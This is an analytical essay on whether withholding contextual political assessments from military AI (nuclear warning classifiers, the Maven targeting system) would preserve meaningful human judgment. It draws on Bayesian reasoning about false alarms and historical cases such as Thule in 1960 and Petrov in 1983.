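# Withholding Information from Military AI Systems as a Safeguard

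## Where does AI enter military decisions, and who decides now?

One possible safeguard on military artificial intelligence (AI) is to deliberately withhold some relevant information from the system, so that the human who receives its output can weigh it against information the system lacks. The main candidate for withholding is the contextual political assessment, which is a judgment of the political situation, an opponent's intentions and one's own government's aims. An infrared satellite's record of a hot plume over a missile field is sensor data, whereas the view that the government owning that field has no reason to attack this week is a contextual political assessment. If only the human holds that assessment, the AI's output cannot settle the decision alone. Few writers set out the idea in full, so readers have to piece much of it together from related debates about nuclear warning,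 targeting software and people's deference to computers.

Those debates concern two different decisions. One is whether an alarm about incoming nuclear missiles is real, a decision that arises rarely and must be made within minutes. The other is whether to strike a target that software has recommended, a decision that officers began making hundreds of times a day in 2026.

### A missile alarm, from sensor to president

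An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, software and staff that detect and assess a possible missile attack. If Russia launched a missile at the United States, American infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within seconds and track it until they burned out. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would track the missile independently once it rose over the horizon.

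Software makes the first classification of a possible missile launch. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes signal-processing units that search incoming sensor data for signs of a launch. If a reading, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, passes a preset threshold, the system generates an alert automatically. In the United States, two independent kinds of sensor must agree before the alert goes to the command centres, a rule called dual phenomenology. Other programs calculate each missile's path, likely point of impact and time to target, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Analysts verify the results, but they have so little time that software engineers configured in advance does much of the calculation.

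Staff add the political context at the next step. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, assesses the satellite and radar data in light of current geostrategic intelligence and passes its assessment upward (Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, shows how much this context can matter through a hypothetical crisis in which satellites register ambiguous heat signatures after diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed and Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles. Much of what makes those signatures frightening is the political situation, which infrared sensors don't measure.

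Officials then discuss the alarm in a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. In the first, they assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate a response, and a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. The participants include the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) and the president, who alone can order nuclear use. The process can end early, as it did in 1979, when a training tape error at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference but the participants did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

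All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from submarines or regional launchers. Sankaran gives a range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. Detection, cross-checking and the early conferences use up part of that time, so leaders have minutes to decide once they hear of an attack. Sankaran cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that this arrangement leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

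Leaders have the least time to decide under launch on warning, a policy of being able to retaliate after an attack is detected but before it lands. A president would rely on it to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them in their silos. A government could instead wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole strike before retaliating. American plans contain elements of all three, according to Hays, and Washington deliberately keeps its choice ambiguous.

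People in the chain have overruled the machines before. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite alarm as false, although the system gave it the highest degree of certainty. One reason he later gave was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, a judgment about enemy behavior that was not in the satellite data. He also spoke of a gut feeling and of not wanting to be responsible for a third world war, so it is unclear how much that judgment influenced his decision.

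### A target, from data feed to strike

A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses information, or recommends actions, while a human formally decides. The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026, in enough detail to follow a single recommendation.

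Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other feeds into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of targets of a certain kind (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders), and the system ranks them by strategic importance. For a radar station, for example, it then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. An officer reviews the target and selects the strike package by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes.

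It is harder to say where political judgment enters this sequence than in the missile case. The officer's review is the most obvious place, but ranking targets by strategic importance arguably involves political judgment too, because importance depends on what the enemy values and what one's own government wants from the war. Anyone who proposes to keep such matters from the software has to address the ranking as well as the officer's final click.

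Militaries are drawn to these systems because they save time and manpower. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003. It sees room for similar gains in more routine work, such as resupplying artillery units with ammunition or shortening the 72-hour cycle in which planners prepare each day's air sorties. In both cases the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets in individual units. CSET therefore recommends making the needed data available to the software as the first priority. Policy is moving towards giving these systems more information, and CSET notes that the Pentagon's AI office has had the authority and the task of making this data available since January 2026.

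More data helps with some questions more than others. Software can calculate where a missile will land because physics governs its path. In separate work on the limits of decision support, CSET points out that there are no accurate models of human interactions, and that nobody can fully eliminate the uncertainty in a question like "What will the enemy do?" Combat data is also scarce, and enemy deception or the location of sensors may skew it.

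Armed forces usually answer worries about such software by pointing to a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act, for example by launching a missile, until a person approves. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported. In the same statement, he praised AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds.

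The two halves of that statement are in tension because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an officer might approve a target that the system has marked as a barracks, although a recent photograph on the next screen shows a playground. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments, and critics of the Iran campaign fear it in practice. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who worries that approving a target could become "a mere formality".

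Human review can also fail without any bias, because it adds little when the reviewer relies on the same information as the software. On the first day of the campaign, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by the US command found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. The assessment also found that the building had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, he writes. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and it remains unclear whether AI played a part. Either way, a reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated maps would have found nothing wrong.

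### What is in service in late 2026

Operation Epic Fury is the largest documented use so far. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure does not show how many of the targets were first proposed by software, or how long an officer looked at each. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude.

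The war also widened the system's use. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In May, Stanley spoke of an "insatiable appetite" for it among the troops (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a larger licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October.

Language models now run on classified American networks, though the suppliers have changed. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Anthropic then insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes", rejected the terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides went to court. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified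 work to other suppliers, including everything on Maven, whose users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. These details come from under secretary Emil Michael, as quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

A separate platform, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models for office work and other tasks, and 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials intend to put frontier models, the most capable on the market, on the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter rules. Top-secret networks carry the intelligence on foreign governments that a contextual political assessment draws on, so a model installed there may be on the same network as the documents that the safeguard would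 withhold from it.

American allies are also buying Maven. NATO's version reached initial operating capability in 2026 and is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, the half of the alliance's command structure that runs its missions. All 32 member states have access, and the alliance expects to extend it further, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The article reports that the American colonel in charge of the rollout finds the generals keen and the middle ranks reluctant to give up PowerPoint. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million that covers every command and branch of its forces. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the software will run on both classified and unclassified systems, and that the defence minister promised that the keys, servers and data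 would belong to the Polish military alone. That promise protects the information from outsiders but doesn't limit what Polish staff may enter into the software.

### What is not public about nuclear command

Much less is known about AI in the nuclear chain, though the public commitments are fairly clear. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Congress had already declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision. Neither statement rules out using AI in the work before that decision, and Cotton said in the same testimony that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making.

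How far AI has been integrated into nuclear command is secret, so Saltini and colleagues had to infer it from open sources. They think it highly likely that integration has begun, and they expect AI mainly in strategic warning and decision support, where it could tell warheads from decoys and detect changes in an adversary's behaviour. Some of their inferences rest on little evidence. For instance, they expect AI in a new Navy data link, although the manufacturer's description does not mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but testing a model at a laboratory is a long way from connecting it to a warning centre. The directives on how a system qualifies for nuclear command are classified, as Hays notes, so outsiders cannot check what they require of software that learns from data.

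The American case may not apply to other nuclear states, whose systems differ. Saltini and colleagues write that China's system has less old hardware to work around, so new technology can be added faster, and that collective bodies led by the prime ministers oversee the Indian and Pakistani structures. It is not publicly known whether any AI model helps classify missile alarms in the United States today. It is also not known whether such a model would receive only the satellite and radar tracks, or also the geostrategic intelligence that NORAD's staff weigh against them.

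## What exactly would be withheld, and who has proposed it?

Withholding means deliberately keeping information from an AI system as a safeguard, so that a human has to add it. Somebody must have been able to supply the information and have known that it was relevant to the decision. It would not count as withholding if a warning model received only satellite and radar tracks because its engineers had no use for anything else, or because security officers refused to connect it to intelligence files.

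The safeguard also requires a person to have the information withheld from the AI. If the officer who reviews an AI-generated plan has no more information than the software, the reviewer lacks the same facts. Withholding deliberately gives the human private information, which is relevant information that one party to a decision has and the other lacks.

### The information at issue

*KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in Military Early Warning Systems"), by the German computer scientists Bläsius and Siekmann (2021), makes the distinction on which the proposal is based. They write that sensor data can give hints of an attack but no certainty, so whoever assesses an alarm must also consider the world political situation and how their own side sees the opponent. They leave calculating a flying object's speed, height and heading to machines, because humans could not do it in time. They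 think either humans or machines might be better at judging the political situation and the plausibility of an attack pattern.

The contextual political assessment covers four kinds of information:

- the political situation, such as whether two governments are in a crisis and what each has threatened
- the opponent's presumed intentions, such as an intelligence service's view that a missile unit has left its base for an exercise
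- the government's own aims and thresholds, including what it wants from a war and what would lead it to use nuclear weapons
- diplomatic contacts under way, such as a ceasefire offer passed through a third country

Some of this information is much easier to withhold than the rest. Newspapers cover the political situation every day, so some version of it is in the training data of any model trained on public text. A secret ceasefire offer may appear in only a handful of documents. Unfortunately, the information that is easiest to withhold is not always the most useful to withhold. For a missile alarm, the opponent's intentions probably matter more than one's own negotiating terms, and newspapers constantly speculate about those intentions.

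Any rule would also have to specify whether it covers only finished judgments or also the data behind them. In March 2018 the German armed forces started Preview, a project to predict crises and wars with AI. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, its sources include secret intelligence, trade data, market prices, crime rates and opinions on social networks. A forecast of war built from thousands of market prices and similar figures is a political assessment, even though a single price is not. If the rule banned only finished judgments, a capable model could still try to rebuild them from the data, but banning the data as well would take away information that logistics and targeting software use for ordinary work.

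Preview raises a second difficulty. Bläsius and Siekmann saw no sign of a link between the project and nuclear warning, but noted that officials in an alarm conference might have access to such a system and that its prediction of war could sway them. Those officials would have information that the alarm software lacked, but it would have come from another machine. A government that wants an independent human judgment therefore has to examine every system its officials consult, as well as the one that raises the alarm.

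### Four places where information can enter

Information can reach an AI system through its training data, its live inputs, the databases and tools it may consult, and the memory it carries between tasks.

Developers can remove a subject from a model's training data, the material it learns from before anyone uses it. This is called data filtering, and how well it works is disputed. A defence ministry that buys a commercial model usually cannot do this. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war* that the buyer of an off-the-shelf model cannot redevelop its core and can only make comparatively small adjustments through fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data. The ministry can leave cabinet minutes out of the fine-tuning data, but it cannot easily remove what the model has already learned from decades of published diplomatic history.

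Live inputs are whatever the system receives for the task at hand. An alarm classifier with a fixed format for radar returns has no field for a minister's opinion. A chat assistant accepts any text, so an officer trying to help could give it the withheld information in one sentence ("the embassy thinks they're bluffing"). Rules for staff therefore matter as much here as software design. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users who dislike a restricted system may bypass it and use the freely available version.

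An AI system with access to databases and tools can fetch information that nobody gave it. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes databases that link reports and images by meaning rather than by keyword, and AI agents that continuously scan them for patterns. In such a system, a question about a missile base could bring up a diplomatic cable that mentions the base. To prevent this, administrators would have to give the AI system its own access rights, narrower than those of the officer using it. If it inherited the officer's rights, it could read everything the officer can, leaving the officer with no private information.

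Memory consists of notes or past conversations that a system keeps and consults later. If a staff officer uses an assistant to summarise the terms of a possible ceasefire on Monday and to rank targets on Thursday, and the assistant keeps its notes, the ceasefire terms may influence the ranking without the officer noticing. The staff could erase the memory between tasks, or use separate copies of the model for political and military work. Müller and colleagues suggest keeping thorough logs of a model's inputs and outputs. An inspector could use these to check whether political material had reached the model, but the logs would contain that material, so the model must not be able to search them.

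### Secrecy, missing data and unwritten knowledge

Ordinary secrecy rules also keep information from AI systems, but their purpose is to prevent leaks. Withholding would apply even if the information could never leak. For example, a government that practised withholding would keep the political assessment even from a model that security officers had approved for a top-secret network. Secrecy rules can happen to keep the same information from a system, but only until somebody approves connecting the system to it.

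A lack of data is different again, because nobody has the missing information. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that military problems tend to be ambiguous and that reliable data about them is sparse. Data on decisions to go to war is especially sparse. Müller and colleagues note that each war involves one such decision, typically against a new enemy, whereas the fighting that follows involves many decisions to use force. A model trained on so few examples may judge badly, and its users have no better record with which to correct it.

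Some knowledge stays with humans because they cannot write it down. Stanislav Petrov distrusted the 1983 alarm partly because of a gut feeling, which no programmer could have written into the Soviet software. A programmer could have included his point about the five missiles, and so could in principle have withheld it. CSET similarly notes that in intelligence work, traditional methods that draw on a richer understanding of context can be more valuable than the output of decision-support software. Such knowledge gives humans an advantage over the machine without any policy, but the advantage is unreliable because, as Bläsius and Siekmann observe, the outcome of a human decision can depend on who happens to be on duty.

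### Two test cases

For an alarm classifier that sees only radar data, whether the political assessment is being withheld depends on the task. If the classifier labels each track as a warhead, a satellite or debris, leaving the assessment out isn't withholding, because it is hardly relevant: a warhead follows the same path in a crisis as in a calm week. If the classifier instead estimates the probability that an attack is under way, the assessment is relevant, because politics affects how likely an attack was before the radar detected anything. Designers who leave it out so that officials can add it themselves are withholding it.

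The designers might also have left the information out because connecting the intelligence files was too expensive. The software would behave the same way, and officials would have the same advantage over it. Only designers who were withholding the information deliberately would refuse a later offer to connect the files. A government that relies on the safeguard therefore has to record the omission as a requirement, or a later engineer may mistake it for a defect and connect the files.

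The other case is a planning assistant that doesn't know the government's negotiating position. Suppose a government is secretly prepared to give up a port in exchange for a ceasefire, and the assistant proposes a costly operation to hold that port. This is secrecy if the foreign ministry kept the position from the assistant for fear of a leak, but withholding if the ministry wanted a human to check the plan against the position.

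That check requires a reviewer who knows about the port, and many planners would not. Governments share their negotiating positions with few people, so the person who knows might be a minister several levels above the planner. The minister might see only a summary of the operation, or hear of it after it has begun. The arrangement would meet the definition of withholding only if somebody who knows the position reviews the plan in time to stop it. Even then, the staff would have spent hours on a plan the assistant would not have proposed had it known the government's aims.

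### The search for an author

Nobody appears to have set out this proposal in full. Two works look like probable sources because they deal with AI in decisions about war and with the political context of missile alarms.

One is the paper by Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, which sets out ten "pillars" of responsible practice for integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. The paper says that rules may forbid some training material in a model that advises on the use of force, but its concern is with poisoned, biased or fictional material that would make the advice worse. Withholding would remove accurate material that could improve the advice. The paper also considers fine-tuning a model on "potentially hidden or secret" sources to improve its performance, which is the opposite of withholding.

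They come closest when they discuss errors. They worry that more automation could mean fewer checks of the kind Petrov made, and they suggest separate in-house systems that would compare a model's output with military, political and legal doctrine. Political knowledge would then be used outside the model to check its output. But the check would be another piece of software, and the model could still have the same knowledge.

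The other candidate is Bläsius's book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* ("Artificial Intelligence and War"), which Springer published in February 2026. Marischka's long review, *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (2026), describes the book's treatment of accidental nuclear war, launch on warning, cyberweapons and superintelligence, but mentions no proposal to keep political information from AI. The book's 247 pages could still contain one, but the review gives no reason to credit Bläsius with the idea.

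In an earlier article, he and Siekmann conclude that launching a counterattack on the basis of early warning is unacceptable, whether humans, machines or both make the decision. Withholding information from the machine is one way of combining the two, so on their view it would leave the main danger in place. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short English article on the same subject published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, stresses the human ability to judge global political contexts. It recommends more trust and information exchange between nuclear powers, arms agreements and a ban on automatic decisions to use nuclear weapons, but does not suggest limiting the information given to the machine.

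### The nearest stated positions

Matei and Reed come closest in wording. Writing for the US Army War College, they argue that "deliberately structured information asymmetry" is the essence of mission command, the army's practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to achieve it. Detailed data flows up from the field and short statements of intent flow down. They cite research on information overload, which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. In their scheme, AI would process all the data and pass each commander only what they need.

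The asymmetry is therefore the reverse of the one withholding would create. In Matei and Reed's fictional opening scenario, the software has far more information than a Ukrainian intelligence officer, who requests a strike on the basis of a single alert without seeing the feeds behind it. Their main aim is speed, and they cite a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. They also propose to measure commanders' trust by how often they adopt the system's recommendations. Under withholding, a very high adoption rate would be a warning sign, because it would suggest that officers were not using what they alone knew. Matei and Reed's general point, that an organisation can decide who knows what and that giving everyone everything is not always best, still applies to withholding.

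The Brookings paper comes closer to this idea. It argues that AI will increase the need for people who can decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and which actions to take. It also argues that even junior personnel will have to understand political considerations and the local context, and that adversaries will have a reason to attack that human skill. This supports the idea that political judgment belongs with people. However, the paper calls for them to use that judgment to guide the AI, and the most direct way to do so is to tell it what they know.

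Other authors divide the work in a similar way without withholding anything from the machine. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes a shift in which software assembles the picture and humans interpret it and judge the risks. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, assigns speed and prediction to AI, and context, judgment and accountability to humans. It also calls for continuous interaction between humans and AI, which over time would probably give the machine much of the human's context.

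Some proposals protect human authority by limiting what a system may do rather than what it knows. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a ban on AI advice about nuclear strategy, or at least tight technical limits on it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, would place a state-owned software layer between a supplier's model and any action, so that the model can recommend actions but never authorise them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The layer could also filter what reaches the model, but its purpose is to stop a commercial supplier from gaining control over military decisions.

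### The argument, reconstructed

A complete case for withholding needs six premises.

1. The decision depends on political information as well as sensor data. Bläsius and Siekmann support this for missile alarms, as does bidt. It is less obvious for a routine strike in a war that is already under way, although ranking the targets, as Maven does, may involve political judgment.

2. A system with all the relevant information will tend to settle the decision, even if a human formally makes it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* observes that when a human authorises force, the system has already shaped the framing of the choice. The bidt article goes further and argues that staff assessing an alarm "can only believe what the machine delivers", because they have no time to check it. That remark is awkward for withholding, though. It concerns warning systems that work mainly from sensor data,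 so staff might defer to a machine even when they know more about the politics than it does.

3. A person who knows something the system doesn't can catch errors that an equally informed reviewer would miss. The Modern War Institute at West Point provides indirect support. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls real-time human override fragile, partly because operators face "the same informational constraints as the system" and can process far less data. Withholding would loosen the constraints on the operator's side. The article also blames stress, cognitive bias and differences between individuals, none of which withholding would cure.

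4. Human political judgment is good enough to be worth relying on. In 2021 Bläsius and Siekmann thought that people still had the better judgment, while machines could use more data. The gap has since narrowed: *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found sophisticated reasoning by frontier models in simulated nuclear crises. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels because its judgment will far surpass that of humans in some complex domains. Anyone who accepts that forecast has a strong reason to give the machine the political assessment too. The case for withholding can survive without humans being the better judges, but their separate judgment must catch enough errors to make up for the advice that the machine could have given.

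5. The system stays ignorant. Someone has to close all four routes, and the model must not be able to infer the missing assessment from what it still receives.

6. The protection is worth more than the accuracy and time it costs. Bläsius and Siekmann give a reason to doubt this, since they argue that a warning component which ignores the political situation makes false alarms dangerous even in peacetime.

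## How could a human who knows more than the machine catch its errors?

A false alarm from a machine that doesn't use political information is less dangerous if a person takes that information into account afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the correct way to do this. The formula can also show how an official who does it incorrectly could make a doubtful alarm seem certain.

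### Adding politics to an alarm

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely people judged an event to be before the new evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. The posterior odds are the updated odds given the evidence. If information were withheld from the machine, it would estimate the likelihood ratio from its sensors, and an official would estimate the prior odds from the political situation.

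Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm sounds in 99% of the hours in which an attack begins and in 0.01% of harmless hours. The likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 0.01%, or 9,900. Such a system would raise roughly one false alarm a year, which is not far from the American record. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, report that each year from 1977 to 1983 the United States held zero or two threat assessment conferences and 43 to 255 lower-level conferences.

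If relations are calm, the chance of an attack in any given hour might be 1 in 10 million. Ten million such hours would include about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, the chance of an attack in any given hour might be 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand crisis hours would include about one real attack and one false alarm, so an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real.

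The sensor evidence is identical in the two situations, so a reviewer who had only that evidence could not tell them apart. An official who also knew that relations were calm would have good reason to doubt the alarm, however strong the signal looked.

The meaning of the machine's number matters a great deal. If engineers trained a classifier on simulated data in which half the examples were attacks, it would display the alarm above as 99.99% certain, because a ratio of 9,900 applied to even odds gives that figure. An official who read it as the chance of an attack would overestimate that chance by a factor of 1,000 in calm times. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), an American radar system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty in 1960. How the system calculated that percentage is unclear, but if it assumed even odds, the calm prior above would reduce the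 chance of an attack to about 0.01%.

The prior is the weak point, because there is no long record of nuclear attacks to estimate it from. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper on this use of the rule, warns that the figures may be fuzzy with so little evidence. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem when they modelled how likely leaders would be to launch in response to a mistaken warning that had reached the highest level. For calm periods they had one case, from 1995, when Russian leaders did not launch after a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm. They had no cases for crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

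An imprecise prior does more harm in a crisis than in calm times. If the calm prior in the example is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the chance of a real attack is still only between 0.01% and 1%, and the official should reach the same decision. If the crisis prior is wrong by the same factor, the chance could be between 9% and 91%. Two well-informed advisers could easily disagree by that much about an opponent's intentions.

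### Counting the crisis twice

Now suppose the machine has received the political assessment. In the crisis it uses the prior of 1 in 10,000 and reports a 50% chance of attack. An official who assumes that this figure reflects only the sensors may adjust it for the crisis, which in the example makes an attack 1,000 times more likely than in calm times. The official would then multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise 50% to 99.9%, counting the crisis a second time with no new evidence.

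Something similar was possible in the American warning system. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior and quote the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. By his account, positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a tense political situation and one faulty sensor could have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

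In the example, a crisis and one alarm give a 50% chance of attack, which is too low to be called "high confidence". Leaders who received that label would also have known about the crisis from their own briefings, and could have counted it twice. It is unknown whether any leader did so, and there is no public record of an American alarm reaching the missile attack conference where they would have had to decide. But NORAD's staff still weigh geostrategic intelligence before passing their assessment upward, so leaders could still make the same mistake unless the staff specify what went into the assessment.

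The opposite mistake, correcting for something the machine has already taken into account, can hide a real attack. Suppose relations are calm and two independent sensors both raise an alarm, each with a likelihood ratio of 9,900. Multiplying the calm prior by both ratios gives odds of about 9.8 to 1, or a 91% chance of attack. If the machine has already allowed for the calm, 91% is the right answer. But an official who thinks engineers set up the machine for a crisis might divide the odds by 1,000 to allow for the calm, reducing the 91% to 1%.

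That calculation also depends on the sensors being independent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) analyses when an intelligence analyst should warn of an attack, allowing for both independent and correlated signals. Correlated signals are weaker evidence, because one fault can produce them all. In June 1980 a single NORAD computer sent several command posts the same false warning. Some of the zeros in its missile count had become 2s, so first 2 and then 200 submarine missiles appeared to be on their way. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives the official explanation, which was that a 46-cent chip had failed. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders went no further because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual.

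### Showing the ratio on its own

A simpler remedy for double counting is to have the machine report the likelihood ratio separately. Its display could show that the sensor readings are 9,900 times more likely in an attack than otherwise, and give the prior it used on another line. An official who disagreed with the prior could replace it. This would let officials avoid double counting without withholding information about the crisis from the machine.

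Double counting is therefore a fairly weak argument for withholding. The official needs to know which information went into the number, and withholding is only one way to arrange that. But it is harder to get wrong. A model that learns from sensor data and political reports together may produce one probability, and its developers may be unable to tell how much each contributed. If the model never received the political reports, they don't have to separate the two. A display with several numbers also depends on an official under great time pressure reading the right one.

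Neither arrangement completely separates sensors from politics, because the likelihood ratio can itself depend on the political situation. In a crisis an opponent may disperse launchers, test missiles or jam radars, any of which could raise the false alarm rate. If that rate rose tenfold, to 0.1% of harmless hours, the ratio would fall from 9,900 to 990 and the chance of a real attack from 50% to 9%. A machine without information about the crisis would still report 9,900. The official would have to supply the prior and also correct the ratio, which would require a good deal of knowledge about the sensors.

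Some evidence means little unless one knows the political situation. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure, and that in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a positive sign of attack. In calmer times, the same failure would be a maintenance problem. A machine without the political assessment could report the failure but could not properly estimate how strongly it pointed to an attack.

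### October 1960: the moon over Greenland

The arithmetic shows only that an official with a good prior could catch a false alarm. The historical cases that people cite for and against human judgment are less clear, partly because the best-known accounts omit some of the evidence.

On 5 October 1960, days after the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. According to a popular story, officers dismissed the alarm because Moscow would not attack the United States while he was there. The story fits the argument for withholding very well, because Khrushchev's presence in New York made an attack much less likely and the radar had no data on it.

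The story appeared early, in an essay about civil defence in the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961). In the essay, Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, asks where Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York City. The essayist calls this "one reason" the United States did not retaliate, but gives no source.

The military's own histories explain the decision differently. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, which covers the radar network that included Thule, the moon set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, and NORAD's staff treated it as false because no predictions of impact followed. A computer can calculate where a real missile will land, but the moon had no impact point to calculate. The echoes also took 20 minutes to move from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, which is very slow for a missile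 that flies for only about half an hour. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also mentions the missing impact points, and its account of the alarm does not mention Khrushchev. Time magazine, describing a television reconstruction of that night, reported that the computers could find no point of origin for the objects either.

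Wright notes that some accounts describe the officers calmly checking the system, while others describe a sense of panic. Slemon may well have asked his question, and the answer would have been a sensible reason for doubt. But the officers could have reached the same conclusion from the machine's own output, and the official histories indicate that they did. The case is therefore only weak evidence that political context helps humans catch a machine's errors. Khrushchev's visit was also front-page news, so a machine with access to newspapers would have had the same information.

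The false alarm of November 1979 is even less encouraging. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was among the best-informed people in Washington about Soviet intentions. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, gives Brzezinski's account of that night in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. An aide phoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to call the president, the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. A check against independent sensors ended the alarm, not Brzezinski's political knowledge.

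### September 1983: five missiles

Stanislav Petrov's rejection of the Soviet satellite alarm is the most famous case of a human overruling a warning system. The bidt article draws a lesson from it about human political judgment, but the political context in September 1983 made an attack more plausible.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political tensions surrounding the alarm. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was a cover for an invasion. Soviet forces had also shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Anyone who based the prior probability of an attack on the political mood would have raised it. According to the paper, Petrov dismissed the alarm "despite the political tensions at the time".

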